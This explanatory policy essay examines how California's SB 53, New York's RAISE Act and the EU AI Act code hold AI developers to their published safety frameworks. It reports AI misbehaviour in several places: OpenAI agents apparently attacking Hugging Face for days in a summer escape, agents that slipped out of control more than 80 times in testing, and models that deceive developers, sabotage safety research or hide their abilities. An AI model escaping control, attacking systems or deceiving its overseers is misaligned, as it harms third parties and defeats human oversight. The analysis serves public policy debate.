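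Investors also get a different kind of disclosure from the one the public needs. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the company says little there about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus. Anthropic did warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But a reader who wants to know whether a particular safeguard works will learn more from a system card than from a list of risks to the share price.

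The threat of lawsuits encourages companies to publish long lists of risks. By Mills's count, Anthropic's risk warnings are about four and a half times as long as Meta's were when it went public. Some of the extra length reflects unusual risks, and some of the disclosures are useful. But a long warning also protects the company, because it makes it harder for investors to say later that they didn't know.

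The threat of investor lawsuits also gives lawyers a reason to remove precise promises. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal company. Its reasons may have had as much to do with sales as with legal risk.

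## What changes when the law makes developers follow their own published policies?

Investors can usually sue a developer for misdescribing its safety policy, but not for abandoning it. California's SB 53 makes the policy binding on large developers, and the state can fine them for breaking it even if no customer or investor lost money.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion operations a second, would need almost four months to do that many. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

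A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects:

- using national, international and industry standards
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and checking whether models reach them
- applying safeguards based on the results
- reviewing risks and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards
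- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new report
- protecting the weights of unreleased models
- identifying and responding to serious incidents
- making sure that staff carry out the policy
- managing the risks of models it uses internally, including models that get around oversight

The framework only has to cover catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. SB 53 therefore offers little to users who just want honest treatment. Anthropic's hidden limit on Fable 5 created no risk of this kind. The most relevant requirement is that developers list any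 "generally applicable restrictions" on a new model's use in their report on it, and Anthropic had described the limit in its system card.

Developers must publish that report by the day they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information meets the requirement. Google's 2025 explanation that Gemini 2.5 Pro was "experimental" would be much weaker under this rule, because the rule exempts a release only if its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Companies may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but they must generally describe what they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

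SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, and it bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest belief isn't enough if the company had no sensible basis for it.

Under SB 53, a developer can change its framework at any time. It must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new version and a justification. Nobody has to approve the change or find the justification convincing. The law allows a developer to rewrite its policy before departing from it, as Anthropic did after its February 2026 rewrite. However, a large developer would break the law today if it did what xAI did in August 2025, when it released a model that failed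 the honesty threshold in its framework at the time. The 30-day window also means a company could start following a new policy while the public is still reading the old one.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. By January 2026, OpenAI's revenue was more than that every half-hour. Smaller frontier developers must also publish basic reports and avoid false statements, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

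The law probably does more to help the state discover breaches. It bars developers from punishing employees who work on serious risks if they report a violation to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The public won't see these reports, because California exempts them, along with companies' incident reports, from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

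### Two complaints against OpenAI

In February 2026, less than six weeks after the law took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Midas Project's argument that, under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this rating required extra safeguards to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

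OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). It called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card. Based on tests and the judgment of internal experts, OpenAI had concluded that the model lacked such autonomy, though it admitted it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, the safety advocate, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

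The good-faith exception covers only statements, so it wouldn't excuse a breach of the framework itself. If a court agreed with the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI would have broken the law whatever its staff believed, although their good faith might reduce the fine. A court that found both readings reasonable would probably be reluctant to punish the company for choosing one. OpenAI also has to explain why it put the clarification in a system card. If the clarification changed what the framework required, the company arguably had to publish a revised framework with a justification.

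The second complaint, in September, is easier to check. In May, OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company committed to placing each new model in one of three tiers in each area. No tiers appeared in the system cards for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full version in July, or GPT-6 Astra in September.

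OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It told Fortune that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages serious risks, and that the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. It had assessed all these models under the older framework and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity.

That answer is reasonable for cyber risk, where readers could see a result under a different name. It is much weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework doesn't assess. SB 53 requires the report on each model to summarise the catastrophic risk assessments conducted under the framework, even if OpenAI argues that it promised only to assign tiers, not to publish them. OpenAI therefore either broke the framework by not assessing loss of control or should have published a summary of its assessment.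 Manipulation is a harder case because it isn't on the statute's list of catastrophic risks.

The maximum fine under SB 53 depends on how a court counts violations, which the law doesn't specify. Three releases without tiers could count as three violations, with a maximum penalty of $3 million. If the court counted each release's four missing tiers separately, there would be 12 violations and a maximum penalty of $12 million.

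As of early December 2026, California doesn't appear to have brought a case over either complaint. In February, the attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). The state could be investigating the complaints privately, but its one public case against OpenAI over model safety is about a different issue.

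### Why the summer escapes fell outside the law

SB 53 didn't oblige OpenAI to report that its models had broken into Hugging Face in July. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger. But there are only four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
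2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. (This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.)

The Hugging Face attack isn't known to have hurt anyone or caused anything close to $1 billion in damage. The fourth category fits best, but a model that escapes through a security flaw hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. The developer is also the first to judge whether the risk has materially increased, and has an obvious reason to decide that it hasn't.

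Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they manage the risks of internal models that circumvent oversight. Because they must also follow those frameworks, a company that promised to monitor its tests constantly and then didn't could be fined even if it had no incident to report.

Bonta relied on older laws instead. His office opened a formal investigation of the attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the statute on public nuisances (activities that interfere with the rights of a whole community), but not SB 53.

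The state alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had assured the public it conducted such tests under strict control. It also accuses the company of failing "to comply with its own internal policies". If OpenAI had published those policies in its framework, breaking them would also violate SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, so the state could use such a violation to support the current case. That law also lets a judge order a company to change its conduct, whereas the penalty clause in SB 53 allows only fines.

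During the state's investigation, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. SB 53 may not have required the company to report any of those incidents. Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling, and the complaint describes the company's response to the subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified, and promised to keep working with the attorney general (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

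OpenAI had already asked California in August to fill part of this gap by making developers monitor models during training and testing for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information, The Next Web reports. This rule would clearly cover the Hugging Face attack, but might not cover a model that tricked only its own developer, however dangerous its behaviour. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. The request came in the last days of the legislative session, so lawmakers had little time to act.

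Darren Kimura objected that the extra costs would protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI (2025) had raised a similar objection in an August 2025 letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, which asked California to avoid duplicating other governments' rules. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the company's warning about compliance costs: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

The strength of the objection depends on who would have to follow the new rules. If California kept the $500 million revenue threshold, most start-ups would be exempt. The burden would fall on companies just above the threshold, which would need much of the same monitoring as OpenAI but have far less money to pay for it. Even so, a rule can help an established company while making everyone safer.

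### Does the law reward vague promises?

Critics of SB 53 make the more basic objection that if a company can be fined only for breaking its own rules, it has a reason to write rules too vague to break. xAI's threshold was a number, so anyone could see that its coding model had failed. If xAI had promised only to "take honesty into account", it would have had no failure to explain. Gallagher repeats the complaint of Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, that AI companies shouldn't grade their own homework, and adds that they also write the grading standards.

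The fines alone give companies only a weak reason to be vague. Suppose a framework contains 40 promises that outsiders can check. The company accidentally breaks 5% of them each year, and California fines it $1 million for half of those breaches. The expected cost is

40 × 0.05 × 0.5 × $1 million = $1 million a year.

California's fine is too small to deter a company that wants to break its promises. It also gives companies little financial reason to make their policies vague, since one with $20 billion in revenue would hardly rewrite its safety policy to avoid the fine. Lawyers are more likely to worry that investors and other states could use California's findings in much larger cases.

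Successive frameworks give mixed evidence. These are some of the main changes around the time SB 53 became law:

| Date | Change | Stage of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and allowed itself to lower safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model | Under debate |
| September 2025 | Google added harmful manipulation to its framework and expanded its approach to misaligned models | A week before the governor signed it |
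| December 2025 | Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 | Weeks before it took effect |
| February 2026 | Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally | In force |
| May 2026 | OpenAI published risk tiers, including for manipulation and loss of control | In force |

OpenAI loosened its policy before California passed SB 53, and it wrote the wording it later called ambiguous before there was any fine for breaking it. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after the law took effect, which fits the objection better, but its leaders cited competitors, a reason that would have applied without the law. Google's framework became broader. None of these changes shows that legal risk made companies write vaguer policies, though a company would be unlikely to admit it.

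Developers have responded to the law most clearly by separating legal promises from voluntary ones. When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI did something similar in May. The web page for its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes it as focused on "specific regulatory obligations", while the Preparedness Framework remains the company's main safety policy. This lets a developer make ambitious promises in one document while accepting legal liability only for the other.

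Whether this works is unsettled. SB 53 defines a framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and both companies' older policies seem to fit that description. A court might decide that a developer can't choose which of its policies count. The ban on false statements applies either way, because it covers a developer's statements about catastrophic risk wherever they appear.

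The law controls which subjects a framework must cover more than the standards it must set. Defenders of the law can reply that its list of ten subjects limits how far a company can weaken its framework, since one that didn't define any thresholds wouldn't comply. But a developer could satisfy that requirement by very precisely describing a threshold so high that no model was likely to reach it.

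Public comparison also limits how freely a company can weaken its policy. Anyone can compare the old and new versions, read the company's justification, and ask why a competitor still makes a promise the company dropped. The Midas Project found the missing tiers by comparing OpenAI's framework with its system cards. Such comparisons make weakened policies more visible, but Anthropic and OpenAI had both loosened theirs publicly and accepted the criticism. SB 53 is therefore better at preventing a company from quietly ignoring its policy than from openly weakening it. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, considers the law's requirement a very low standard, which he said made the first alleged violation "especially embarrassing".

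### Stricter versions in New York and Europe

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is very similar to California's SB 53, but the version legislators passed in June 2025 was stronger. It would have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to remodel it on SB 53. The New York law takes effect in January 2027.

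The European Union's AI Act instead sets legal duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet them. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is meant for the most powerful models. The EU presumes a model is in this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

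| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who enforces it | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general | European Commission |
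| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if greater |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

Signing the code gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, but doesn't protect a company that ignores its commitments. The Commission can check whether a company that signed follows the code, and may take the company's commitments into account when setting a fine. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties, but must show in some other way that it meets them and can expect more requests for information.

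The European code deals with vagueness more directly than SB 53 does. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They must also assess four named risks, the same four that appear in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025 but restored manipulation to its published policies in 2026, apparently because the code required it. This is the best evidence that requiring minimum contents can make a developer restore a commitment it has dropped. It also means that the tiers at the centre of the Californian complaint probably came from the code.

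But the European system is less open to the public. Developers send full model reports to the Commission's AI Office and have to publish only a summary, and only when it is needed to assess or reduce risks. OpenAI may therefore have given its tiers to European officials without publishing them, which could satisfy the code but not SB 53.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, require safeguards, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. For a company with $20 billion in worldwide turnover, the maximum fine would be $600 million, or 600 times what California could seek for one violation. Models already on the European market before August 2025 don't have to comply until August 2027. The Commission doesn't appear to have fined any developer under these powers yet, so companies still don't know how strictly it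 will judge them.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could override SB 53 and the RAISE Act with a federal law. The House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to block enforcement of most state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate rejected the idea 99 to 1 that July. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told other agencies to pressure states through federal funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, however, and SB 53 remains in force.

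Barmann reports that when California sued OpenAI in November, Congress had still not passed a pending comprehensive AI bill, despite support from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI says it wants states to adopt compatible rules that eventually become a national standard, and it has backed New York and Illinois laws with stronger requirements than SB 53. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, expects Congress to act in early 2027 and wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development.

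The order in which Congress cancels state laws and builds a federal replacement matters. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, criticised a proposed federal framework because Congress could cancel state laws immediately, while their replacement would take years to build. The proposal's rules on testing, whistleblowers and liability used the term "severe risk" without defining it. The proposal also left a federal agency to develop missing tests later with the companies that would have to take them.

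If the federal government adopts incident-reporting rules at least as strict as California's, the state can let developers follow those instead. A developer that chose this option and then broke the federal rules would still be violating SB 53. But SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress overrode state laws before a federal replacement was ready, developers' frameworks would be voluntary again in the United States.
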